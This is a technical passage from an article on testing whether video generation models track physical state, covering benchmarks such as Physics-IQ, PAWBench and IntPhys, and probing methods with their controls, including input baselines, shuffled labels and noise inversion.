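Choi and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter generator to produce a panoramic video of the surroundings alongside the main view, so that an object outside the main view stays visible in the panorama. They compared it with a version that had the same inputs but generated only the main view. Generating the panorama lowered the score for objects leaving and returning at the right times from 0.67 to 0.58 on synthetic scenes, but raised the score for moving correctly while out of view from 0.39 to 0.53. A test that checked only whether objects return would therefore have ranked the version without the panorama higher.

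*MemoBench* (2026) used 360 clips to test how models handle objects that disappear and reappear, and no model scored above 0.6 for reappearance. Models without camera controls got inflated consistency scores because they hardly moved the camera, which left them little to remember. The ability to follow a camera path did not guarantee object permanence.

All of these scores come from the frames after the object returns, so they can't show what the model represented while the object was out of view. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) studies this directly in a frozen video predictor, using a probe that estimates the probability, every 0.27 seconds, that the object is still present.

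### Many states for the same video

Even a model with an explicit memory has no uniquely correct state. Take any state $S$ with transition function $f$ and renderer $g$, and let $T$ be any invertible recoding of the state. Define

$$S' = T(S), \qquad f'(S',A) = T\big(f(T^{-1}(S'),A)\big), \qquad g'(S') = g(T^{-1}(S'))$$

If $S'_t = T(S_t)$ at one moment, then

$$S'_{t+1} = T\big(f(T^{-1}(T(S_t)),A_t)\big) = T(S_{t+1})$$

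$$g'(S'_t) = g(T^{-1}(T(S_t))) = g(S_t) = O_t$$

The first line shows that the match holds at every later moment, and the second shows that the frames are identical, so no number of videos can distinguish the two versions.

For the ball without a brick, let $S$ be its position and velocity, $(p, v)$, and let $S'$ be its last two positions, $(q, r)$. The recoding is $T(p,v) = (p - 0.04v,\ p)$, and we can undo it with $p = r$ and $v = 25(r-q)$. The rule that adds $0.04v$ to the position becomes

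$$f'(q,r) = (r,\ 2r-q)$$

At frame 30, the first version stores position and velocity as (0.50, 0.5), and the second stores the previous and current positions as (0.48, 0.50). One frame later, they store (0.52, 0.5) and (0.50, 0.52). Both draw the same picture, but the second has no variable for velocity, so a researcher looking for one number that stays at 0.5 would not find it there.

A recoding can also move the physics out of the transition function. The state could instead be the ball's starting position, its velocity and the frame number $n$. Then $f'$ only adds 1 to $n$, and the renderer computes the position as $p_0 + 0.04nv$. At frame 30 that is −0.10 + 30 × 0.02 = 0.50, as before. This version would suit a generator that denoises all frames together, because it could apply the formula at each frame's tokens without first computing the previous frame. A search for a rule that moves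 the ball from frame to frame would find only the rule that adds 1 to $n$.

Because $T$ must be invertible, no recoding can restore a velocity that the model has lost. Whether the model has the information is therefore still a factual question, even though the encoding is not unique. How easily anyone can read the information depends on $T$, which could be as simple as a change of units or as hard to undo as encryption.

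The question "Does it have a state?" is therefore too vague to test. To make a testable claim, a researcher has to name the variables, such as the hidden ball's position and velocity, and the layers, tokens and noise levels that are supposed to encode them. The researcher also has to specify how they are encoded, for example whether the velocity can be computed as a weighted sum of activations or only by a more complicated function, and predict what changing them would do. For example, halving the encoded velocity from frame 30 onwards should make the ball come out from behind the box at frame 81 instead of frame 56.

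## What generated videos can show about an internal state

Halving an encoded velocity requires access to a model's activations, and the companies behind Veo, Kling and several other leading generators don't provide it. Outsiders can only watch the videos and reason back to what might have produced them. For the hidden ball, the argument goes like this:

1. The video is right: the ball comes out from behind the box when and where it should.
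2. A model can get this right only if it computes the ball's position and velocity.
3. Therefore the model computes the ball's position and velocity.

The second premise is doubtful because a model can copy the usual timing from similar clips. The reverse argument, that the model wasn't tracking the ball because it came out late, assumes that a model that tracks the ball will also draw it correctly. But a model may compute the right position in its middle layers and lose it later, or the prompt, the random noise or the sampling settings may make the video differ from what the model computed.

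How much a video should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{state}\mid\text{video})}{P(\text{imitation}\mid\text{video})} = \frac{P(\text{state})}{P(\text{imitation})}\times\frac{P(\text{video}\mid\text{state})}{P(\text{video}\mid\text{imitation})}$$

Suppose a model that tracks the ball draws an ordinary clip correctly 90% of the time, and a model that imitates similar clips does so 80% of the time (these numbers are invented). A correct clip then raises the odds that a model is tracking the ball by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. With a very slow ball and a box three times as wide, the imitating model might succeed only 10% of the time. If the tracking model still succeeds 90% of the time, a correct clip would raise the odds ninefold.

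Now suppose that rendering is unreliable, so that even the tracking model gets the unusual clip right only 40% of the time. A success still raises the odds fourfold, but a failure lowers them by only a third (0.6/0.9). An unusual scene can therefore make success informative, but failure is weak evidence unless the rest of the model works reliably.

### Small models trained on simulated motion

Whether a scene is unusual for a model depends on its training data, which outsiders don't know for commercial generators. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small generators from scratch on simulated videos of flat, coloured shapes. In the basic scenes, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways fell under gravity. The generators were diffusion transformers with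 between 22 million and 456 million parameters, and they used a frozen, pretrained VAE. Each received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, enough to determine the velocity, and generated the rest. A program then located the balls by colour and compared their velocity with the simulator's.

For the rolling ball, a 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range of sizes and speeds. The simulator's own videos had a measured error of 0.010, so the model had almost no room to improve within that range. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times its error inside.

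More training data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a 90-million-parameter model, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The 456-million-parameter model did no better. The VAE doesn't seem to be the cause, because encoding and decoding correct rolling-ball clips only raised the measured error from 0.0099 to 0.0105.

Kang and colleagues then examined what the models did instead of applying a general rule. They trained one model only on slow balls (speeds from 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0). Given three opening frames of a medium-speed ball, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up towards one of the two training ranges. When the gap between the training ranges was narrower, models mostly got the missing speeds right. In collisions, errors were similarly small for missing combinations of speeds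 that were surrounded by training examples, but large for combinations outside the range of those examples.

Another test trained the model on balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and then showed it slower ones. If all the training balls moved right, the model made the slow balls move too fast. If the training set also included mirror-image videos, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned around and rolled left. Kang and colleagues interpret this as copying the nearest training case. The model must have matched the clips by something other than closest velocity, perhaps by how similar their first frames looked, because a velocity of 1.5 is closer to 2.5 than to −2.5.

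The copying also affected appearance. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square or a red square into a ball as soon as it began generating its own frames. In similar comparisons, colour took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

The models did much better at combining familiar things. In harder scenes, a red ball and four other objects fell and collided. The four objects came from eight types, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible sets. The researchers trained the 456-million-parameter model on 6, 30 or 60 of these sets and tested it on 10 sets it had never seen. People judged 67% of its test videos physically implausible after training on 6 sets, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. Each training set came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with the variety, and the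 experiment can't separate their effects.

The models also did more than replay whole clips. In one training set, each clip showed either a square moving while a ball stood still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. The model trained on these clips could correctly generate both moving at once.

These results are strong evidence that the models did not learn the general rule for constant motion, which works for any speed. They don't show what the models computed inside the training range, where an error of 0.012 would be hard to reach without some accurate measure of the ball's speed. They also don't show which step failed. When a medium-speed ball speeds up, the model may have estimated its speed wrongly from the first frames, updated its position wrongly, or computed the right position and drawn the ball elsewhere. Kang and colleagues considered a model's internal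 knowledge inaccessible, so they relied on its predictions alone.

The models were also much smaller than commercial ones. The largest had about a thirtieth as many parameters as LTX-2's video transformer, and the rolling-ball videos were only 128 pixels wide. A commercial generator is trained on far more kinds of motion, so fewer everyday scenes should fall outside its training range.

### Filmed experiments and visual realism

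A test of commercial generators can at least use scenes that rarely appear in footage. Physics-IQ, a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, includes a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, which should stop the chain. They filmed 66 physical experiments twice from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip if it accepts only images, and generates the next five.

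The benchmark compares the generated video with the real one in four ways. Three use maps of which pixels change to compare where motion happens, where and when it happens, and where and how much it happens. The fourth measures differences in pixel colour. If a ball follows the right path at half the right speed but still crosses the picture, the video scores well on the location of motion but poorly on its timing. The combined score is scaled so that a second real take of the same experiment would get 100.

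The best of the eight original models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that received several frames, scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, the lowest, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video together, it identified Sora's video only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). But eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated. A standard 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.36, so a moderate positive correlation is possible. Sora often cut to a different shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which lowered its score for reasons unrelated to physics.

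Realistic frames are not enough to show that a model has the physics right. In one experiment, a burning match goes into a glass of water and should go out. Runway Gen 3 instead made a candle appear, which the match lit. The sequence was impossible, even though every frame looked good.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 198 test videos and found unclear or incorrect prompts for 69 and motion unrelated to the experiment in 59. They rewrote the prompts, removed the unrelated motion from the comparison and gave every video equal weight. In their June 2026 ranking of six newer models, Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo-1.5 took the top two places, followed by Wan 2.2, Cosmos3-N, Sora 2 and P-Video. The original procedure had ranked Wan 2.2 first and Sora 2 last.

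The new prompts alone raised the scores of five of the six models. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because it moved the camera less. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant information, since the same model can do better with a different prompt. Some of the new prompts also reveal part of the event. In one, a tennis ball "hits the rubber duck", where the original only had it rolling towards the duck. This makes up for the missing speed, but as with the falling apple, the model may be following the words.

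A deeper limitation is that Physics-IQ compares each generated video with one particular recording. A model given only a still image has to choose the ball's speed, so it can generate a physically correct video and still lose points. *RigidBench* (2026) measures individual objects in simulated scenes, which is more direct than comparing maps of changed pixels. But it also uses one reference video per input, even though the first frame and the prompt leave some physical quantities open.

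### Changing one physical detail

Comparing two generated videos avoids the need for a recording. In What-If World, Cai and colleagues take a real frame from a car or a robot and write two prompts that differ in one physical detail, such as whether the car brakes gently or hard. The prompts don't give the consequence, so the model has to predict that hard braking stops the car sooner. The benchmark has 319 such pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each video separately and then checks whether the two differ in the right way. It agreed with human judges 82% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

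Grok Imagine, the best of nine models, averaged 51.7% across four paired checks. But one of those checks is whether the background stays the same, which a model can pass without responding to the change in the prompt. On the check of whether the two videos end in the right difference, Grok Imagine passed 45.1% of the time, Veo 3.1 44.8% and HunyuanVideo-1.5 only 10.7%, even though 64.4% of HunyuanVideo-1.5's individual videos passed the physics check.

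Cai and colleagues emphasise failures that a judge of single videos would miss, such as two convincing braking videos with the same stopping distance. These failures are rare in their data. Both videos passed every individual check in 314 pairs, and the difference in outcome was wrong in about 26 of these (8.3%). Across all nine models, more than 2,000 pairs failed the outcome check, so nearly all of those failures included at least one video that had already failed an individual check.

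The outcomes differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or extent of an action, but in only 14.2% of pairs that changed surface friction and 7.4% of pairs that changed an object's mass. Friction isn't obviously harder to simulate than force. Cai and colleagues suspect that models respond to what is easy to see, since fast and slow acceleration look very different, while a heavy object and a light one can look the same in the first frame.

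When a pair comes out right, the model can't be using one stock clip of a braking car for every prompt, but it could be using two, one for hard braking and one for gentle. Training videos with captions about hard braking probably look different from those about gentle braking, and a model could learn that association without computing a stopping distance. Each prompt also produced only one video, so some of the differences may come from the random noise.

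### Running the same scene many times

Repeated runs can separate such chance differences from real ones and also test whether a model represents uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that a hidden brick blocks the ball, the ball should fail to come out in about 5 of 50 runs. If a model always shows the ball rolling out, each of the 50 videos is plausible, but together they misrepresent how likely the ball is to come out.

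Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, ran 11 generators 50 times on each of 50 scenes, always with the same image and prompt. Half the scenes have known odds, such as a coin toss. For these, the researchers measured the total variation distance between the model's outcome frequencies $p$ and the correct probabilities $q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

If a fair coin lands on heads in 70% of the videos, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, or 20 on the benchmark's scale. The models averaged 31.2. With this number of videos, chance alone would give about 8.3, so the small samples don't explain the result. The best model, Cosmos 3 Super, scored 20.5. In the other 25 scenes, such as flipping a bottle, the possible outcomes are known but their odds aren't. On average, the models produced between 42% and 72% of those outcomes.

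A more direct test of physical state used a pencil standing on its point. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and one that leans left should always fall left. Pu and colleagues tested Wan 2.2 on both cases, then fine-tuned five versions of it on videos with different proportions of left-falling and right-falling pencils. The table gives the share of readable videos in which the pencil fell left.

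| Left-falling videos in fine-tuning | Upright pencil | Left-leaning pencil |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33% | 59% |
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answer | 50% | 100% |

Fine-tuning moved both columns together, so it mainly made the models favor one side, whichever way the pencil was leaning. The original model responded to the lean by 26 percentage points, when it should have responded by 50. With almost 50 videos per scene, a 26-point response is hard to attribute to chance. So whatever the model computes about the pencil's angle has too little effect on the fall.

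Models also responded to things that should have no effect. Pu and colleagues tested them on a Galton board, where pegs deflect a falling ball left or right at random. When a sign suggesting an outcome was added, several models changed how often the ball landed on each side.

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) found similar errors when it tested six models on nine scenes, with 32 runs of each combination. In 28 of the 44 combinations with enough readable videos, the outcomes differed from the correct odds by more than chance would explain. Veo 3.1 produced the same roll in all 32 dice videos. HappyHorse sent a ball left and right equally often at a fork in a track but produced the same roll in almost every dice video, so correct odds in one scene are little evidence of correct odds in another. The test can show that a model's odds are wrong but not that they are right, and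 with 32 runs it reliably detects only large errors.

These benchmarks show that a model can produce a plausible video without getting the range of possible outcomes right. Even correct odds wouldn't show that it computes a physical state. A model could pick one of six numbers at random and draw a die showing it, without representing how the die tumbles. PAWBench scores only the final result, so a spinner that stops on blue counts as blue even if it moved in an impossible way. The pencil is a better test for a physical state because the correct odds depend on the pencil's angle.

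### Correct information that doesn't reach the frames

Some of the same experiments show how a model can fail even when it is able to generate the right outcome. Many generators use classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Sadeghi and colleagues could change this setting in only one model, where lowering it gave more varied outcomes, although fewer of the videos were readable. The network stayed the same, so the narrow range of outcomes came partly from how the videos were sampled.

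Pu and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the starting noise. They drew noise samples in groups of five that differed from one another more than independent samples would, while keeping the distribution of each sample the same. Over 50 runs per scene, Cosmos 3 Super produced 64% of the possible outcomes, up from 55% with independent samples. So the model may be able to generate an outcome even if it never appears in 50 ordinary runs.

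In another test, the prompt stated the desired outcome, so the models didn't have to predict it. Four generators still produced that outcome in only 38% to 58% of runs.

*Thinking in Video* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a generator can answer questions about cause and effect in a scene and, separately, whether it renders the right consequence. Open models produced plausible motion but scored close to zero on the questions. In advanced closed systems, the answers and videos matched better, but the systems still gave the right causal explanation in words more reliably than they showed it in video.

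A system that answers correctly may therefore still generate an incorrect video, and vice versa. But this mismatch doesn't show where the information is. Open generators may fail the questions because nobody trained them to answer any. In a closed system, the explanation may come from a separate language model, like Gemini in Genie 4, instead of the diffusion transformer.

If the ball comes out from behind the box at frame 70 instead of frame 56, the model may have lost track of it at frame 5 and guessed, or it may have had the right position in its middle layers and not used it. Researchers can remove rendering from the test by giving a model ready-made videos of possible and impossible events, but then they must look for the evidence in its activations.

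## How probes read activations and what controls they need

Researchers train a probe on videos for which they already know the answer. To test whether a generator represents a hidden ball's speed, they could render 200 clips of balls rolling behind boxes at different speeds, run each clip through the frozen generator and record its activations. They would then train the probe to predict speed from the activations of 160 clips and test it on the other 40. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, used 200 clips for each kind of motion and used each fifth of them once as the test set.

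### Linear, multilayer and attentive probes

A linear probe predicts the quantity as a weighted sum of activations:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

Here $h$ is a vector of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each of its numbers, and $b$ is a constant. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan has 5,120 numbers per token, so a probe trained on 160 clips has far more weights than examples and could fit any list of speeds perfectly, including a random one. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It minimises

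$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

where a larger $\lambda$ forces the weights closer to zero. Researchers have to choose $\lambda$ using the training clips alone. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an event is physically possible, the weighted sum becomes a probability instead of a speed.

A multilayer probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the answer, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't, for example by multiplying two of them. An attentive probe takes the whole sequence of tokens and learns which ones to combine. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), the attentive probe has a layer in which tokens exchange information and another that gathers the result into a single vector. On one of the paper's tests with pairs of videos, the linear probe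 got 48% of the pairs right from V-JEPA's activations, the multilayer probe 88% and the attentive probe 95%. But an attentive probe is itself a small transformer, so it could find the ball in two frames and work out the speed on its own.

Linear and multilayer probes need a single vector, so researchers usually average the activations over many tokens, which is called pooling. Averaging over all the tokens can weaken the signal. In the earlier Wan example, the ball overlaps about 20 of the 3,600 tokens in a time slot, so if only those 20 carry its speed, the average dilutes the signal 180-fold. Kneifl and colleagues therefore also averaged over a disk around the object with 1.5 times its radius, which covers only 1–2% of the tokens. Their simulator supplies the object's position and could do so even when the object is behind a box, whereas real footage would require tracking. For quantities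 that change during the clip, they averaged over space only and treated each time slot as a separate example.

### Scoring the predictions

The usual score for a numerical quantity is $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Suppose four test clips have true speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.2, 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1. Its squared errors are 0.04, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.10. The mean speed is 2.5, so guessing it every time gives squared errors of 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, or 5 in total. The probe's $R^2$ is therefore $1 - 0.10/5 = 0.98$.

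A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the mean has an $R^2$ of 0. $R^2$ has no lower limit. If every prediction above were 3 units higher, the squared errors would add up to 36.1 and $R^2$ would be −6.22, even though the probe would still rank the four clips correctly.

### Why decodability alone is cheap

Even an $R^2$ of 0.98 may be weak evidence about the generator. The ball's speed follows from its first two frames, so a large network could learn to calculate it from raw pixels. Used as a probe, the same kind of network could calculate the speed from the generator's activations if they still contain the contents of the frames. A strong enough decoder can recover any quantity that a video determines, using the video itself or, often, anything computed from it.

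Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave this objection an exact form for language models. Let $T$ be the quantity of interest, $S$ the model's input and $R$ its activations, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Since the model computes $R$ from $S$,

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

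Processing can lose information about $T$ but can't add any. If different inputs always produce different activations, someone could in principle recover $S$ from $R$, so $R$ contains as much information about $T$ as $S$ does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, in terms of information, finding a quantity in the activations is no different from teaching the probe to compute it. They recommend using the best probe available, however complex.

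A network can change how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reason for probing, though they point out that nobody had defined ease of extraction rigorously. Ease of extraction matters for video generators because each later layer can do only a limited amount of computation. If a weighted sum of activations gives the ball's speed, the next layer can use it almost immediately, but if finding the speed takes a large decoder, the rest of the network may not be able to use it. Researchers should therefore test whether a simple probe reads the speed better from the activations than from the input.

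### Comparing the activations with the input

The most direct control is an input baseline. Kneifl and colleagues applied the same ridge probe to everything their models received about the scene, which was the noisy latent and the first frame, averaged over the same disk. When the latent was 99% noise, this baseline did no better than chance at predicting a rolling ball's speed and direction, but the probe could read both from Wan's activations. By the inequality above, the model can't have added information beyond its input, although Kneifl and colleagues describe it as doing so. The noisy latent must already have contained faint traces of the motion, spread over about 2.1 million numbers, and the transformer gathered them into a form from which a weighted sum could recover the motion.

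A weak baseline can exaggerate the gap between probe scores on the activations and on the input, because averaging or a linear probe may miss information that is in the input. A careful study would therefore also try multilayer and attentive probes on the input. If a small one matches the score from the activations, the generator has done very little to make the information easier to extract. It is also useful to probe a copy of the network with random weights, since even random layers mix the input in ways that can help a probe. In language, John Hewitt and Percy Liang reported in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that probes on one layer of ELMo were about as accurate as probes on a random representation.

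### Shuffled labels and separate videos

Hewitt and Liang also proposed a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones of similar accuracy. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on such a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

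Studies of video use a simpler version of this control. Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the true values among the videos and refitted every probe, repeating this 50 times. The average $R^2$ on held-out videos was −0.056, about as expected when there is nothing to learn. A clearly positive score would have indicated a leak between training and test data.

This control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe computes the property itself. A large network that computed speed from raw pixels would also pass, scoring high on the true speeds and about zero on the shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That inference is too strong for held-out videos, because a probe that does all the computation itself can also be highly selective.

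Leaks usually come from how researchers split the data. If frames 10 and 50 of a clip are in the training set and frame 30 is in the test set, a probe can use the floor and the ball's colour to identify the clip and output the speed it learned for that clip in training. Kneifl and colleagues therefore kept all frames of a video on the same side of the split. Clips that share a scene should also be kept together.

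### Shuffled frames, decoy regions and new scenes

Other controls change what the probe reads. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of each test video before it entered the model, or repeated a single frame for the whole clip, without retraining the probe. For V-JEPA 2.1 on one benchmark, the attentive probe scored 61% whether the frames were in order or shuffled, so its score can't have depended on the order of events. A drop in the score is harder to interpret. For the generator LTX-Video, shuffling cut the score on another benchmark from 84% to 35%. The probe may have relied on motion, but unfamiliar input alone might also have lowered the score, since neither the model nor the probe had been trained on shuffled video.

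Reading activations from a disk around the object needs its own control, because the researcher has used the object's path to choose the tokens. As the disk moves right, it selects tokens further to the right. If activations reveal each token's position, a probe could infer the direction from the choice of tokens alone. Kneifl and colleagues tested this with two decoy disks of the same size on the opposite side of the picture, one following a mirror image of the object's path and the other staying still. Scores from the stationary decoy dropped sharply. The moving decoy retained some information about direction, so part of the real disk's score may come from its path, but the real disk still scored substantially higher.

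A probe may also rely on features of the scene it was trained on, such as how fast the grain of a wooden floor disappears under the ball. The test is to apply it to a new scene without retraining: a different floor, a can instead of a ball, another camera angle or more balls. Here $R^2$ can be misleading. When Kneifl and colleagues moved their probes unchanged, 26 of 57 scores were negative, yet the median correlation between predicted and true values was 0.896. Most of the error was like the constant 3 units in the earlier example. They therefore kept the weights and fitted only a gain $a$ and an offset $b$ on ten videos from the new scene:

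$$\hat{q} = a\,w^\top h + b$$

This tests whether the same direction in the activations still tracks speed, but it uses ten correct answers to adjust the probe's reading. A model that used the unadjusted reading would get the wrong speed, so studies should report scores both with and without the adjustment.

### Getting a real video into a generator

All these tests require researchers to record a generator's activations for a chosen video. This is easy with an encoder, but a generator starts from noise and produces its own video, in which the true speed of objects is unknown. To use a clip with known physics, researchers have to construct the noisy latents that the network would process while generating that clip.

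Kneifl and colleagues used forward noising. They encoded the real clip as $Z_1$, mixed it with random noise $Z_0$ as in training, and ran the network once at each noise level. They left the prompt empty to avoid a mismatch between the text and the clip. Forward noising takes little compute and gives the network the kind of input it was trained on.

Esmati and colleagues object that these latents are not on the path the model would follow. A deterministic sampler reaches each clip from one particular noise sample, and a random sample would lead somewhere else. They instead ran the sampler backwards from the real clip. To undo an Euler step exactly, one would need the velocity at the earlier, noisier point, which is still unknown. They used the velocity at the known point instead:

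$$Z_t \approx Z_{t+\Delta t} - \Delta t\cdot v(Z_{t+\Delta t},\,t+\Delta t)$$

In the earlier example, a step of 0.1 with velocity 1.6 took one number in the latent from 0 to 0.16. If the velocity at the new point is 1.5, the reverse step takes the number back to 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01 instead of 0. Such errors accumulate, but Esmati and colleagues derive a bound on the total that shrinks in proportion to the step size. The bound is about five times smaller with 100 steps than with 20.

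The usual check on the recovered noise is to run it forwards and see whether the original clip returns. This isn't strict enough for probing, because it tests only the end of the path, and the probe reads activations along the way. For a small version of Wan, 20 reverse steps reconstructed the video with a mild loss of quality, but the accuracy of a probe for physical plausibility was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for 100 steps. Accuracy mostly recovered with 40 steps, and partly recovered at 20 steps with Heun's method, a more accurate integration method.

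Kneifl and colleagues read speed and direction well from latents that were off the exact path by design, so Esmati and colleagues' conclusion that the physical signal is specific to that path can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps 20 coarse steps produce latents unlike any training mixture, and the network handles them badly. The two studies also probed for different things, in models of very different sizes.

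A more basic reason the methods may disagree is that forward noising destroys information about the clip, while reverse sampling preserves nearly all of it. At the highest noise level, forward noising leaves nothing of the clip, but the sampler can rebuild the clip from the noise recovered by reverse sampling. Reading a ball's speed at a high noise level is therefore more impressive after forward noising than after reverse sampling, where the "noise" is a recoded version of the video. By then, the network has also processed the reverse-sampled latent dozens of times. The matching input baseline for reverse sampling is the recovered latent at the same noise level. Esmati and colleagues used the clean VAE latent instead. Running both methods on the same model and clips would show how much the choice matters.

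### Possible and impossible events

Many studies probe for plausibility instead of speed, using tests modelled on experiments with infants. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, and interpret a longer look at the impossible one as a sign that it violated the baby's expectations. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), usually called IntPhys, adapted this method into a video benchmark covering object permanence, constant shape and continuous motion. In a typical scene, a screen rises in front of one or two objects, then drops to reveal one or two. The four combinations give two possible clips (one object stays one, two stay two) and two impossible ones (one becomes two, two become one).

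The possible and impossible clips consist of exactly the same frames, so no single frame gives the answer away. This has a consequence for input baselines. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the codes of the two beginnings and $b_1$ and $b_2$ the codes of the two endings. A linear probe adds up a score for the beginning and a score for the ending, so the totals for the two kinds of clip are always equal:

$$s(a_1)+s(b_1)+s(a_2)+s(b_2) = s(a_1)+s(b_2)+s(a_2)+s(b_1)$$

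On IntPhys, if a code treats each frame separately, a linear probe trained with the usual loss does best by ignoring the code and giving every clip a probability of 50%. Wan's VAE comes close to treating frames separately, because each time slot covers only about four frames. Esmati and colleagues found VAE latents at chance and inferred that the transformer constructs the physical signal, but the design of IntPhys makes a result near chance expected whatever the latents contain. A probe that succeeds on the transformer's activations does show that the transformer has combined earlier and later frames. An untrained transformer also combines them, so it is a more informative baseline here than the VAE latents.

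*Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (Weihs et al., 2022) introduced InfLevel, a benchmark that tests continuity, solidity and gravity with filmed and simulated videos. In one kind of impossible clip, an object vanishes from under a cover. Ai2, which publishes the benchmark, allows no training on it, "even of a linear probe", because the score could then reflect how well features can be extracted and matched instead of what the model expects. Esmati and colleagues did train linear probes on it, so their scores show what a probe can extract from the activations when given labelled examples. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but it is different from whether the model finds the events surprising.

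Models that predict can be scored without a probe by using their prediction error as a measure of surprise, but researchers must still choose how to combine surprise across a clip into a single score. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) reports that V-JEPA's error rate on hidden breaks in an object's path is 25.6% when each clip's score is its highest surprise and 0.19% when it is the average.

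Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made *IntPhys 2*, a harder successor to *IntPhys*, after V-JEPA had nearly solved the original. Its main set has 253 realistic scenes of four clips each, some with a moving camera, and every scene involves something hidden. In one, a ball rolls down a path that a brick may block. Humans judged 96% of the clips correctly, while none of the tested models reached 60%, whether scored by surprise or by their answers.

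Krojer and colleagues introduced another benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*. Each item has one question and two nearly identical videos with opposite answers, and a model must get both right. Punzo and colleagues dropped the questions and kept 4,943 pairs that test only whether an event is plausible. More than half of these pairs come from InfLevel, so results on this subset and on InfLevel aren't independent evidence.

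### Chance levels

The same scores can look good or bad depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a probe gives two possible clips plausibility scores of 0.9 and 0.6, gives two impossible clips 0.7 and 0.2, and classifies any clip above 0.5 as possible. The table pairs 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.2.

| Rule | Result in the example | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each clip alone | 3 of 4 right | 1/2 |
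| Pick the impossible clip in each pair | 2 of 2 right | 1/2 |
| Rate the possible clips higher in total | right (1.5 against 0.9) | 1/2 |
| Classify both clips of a pair correctly | 1 of 2 right | 1/4 |
| Rate both possible clips above both impossible ones | wrong (0.6 is below 0.7) | 1/6 |

The 1/4 is the chance that two independent guesses, each right half the time, are both right (½ × ½). For the last rule, four random scores are equally likely to fall in any of 4! = 24 orders. The two possible clips must take the top two places. Each pair of clips can be in either order, so 2 × 2 = 4 orders succeed, and chance is 4/24 = 1/6. Punzo and colleagues use this rule for IntPhys 2, so LTX-Video's 48% is almost three times chance, whereas judging 48% of single clips correctly would be no better than guessing.

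A probe can get fewer pairs right than the 1/4 expected from independent random guesses. When Punzo and colleagues trained an attentive probe for V-JEPA on shuffled labels, it classified 50.6% of single videos correctly but only 10.1% of pairs. It must have got exactly one video right in 81% of the pairs, since 10.1% plus half of 81% is 50.6%. The two videos in a pair have opposite correct answers, so in those 81% the probe gave both videos the same answer, as one would expect when they look almost identical. Small test sets also make scores uncertain. Punzo and colleagues had 51 test scenes for IntPhys 2, so a score of 65% has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, and a gap of 10 points between two models could easily be due to chance.

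## What probes find inside video generators

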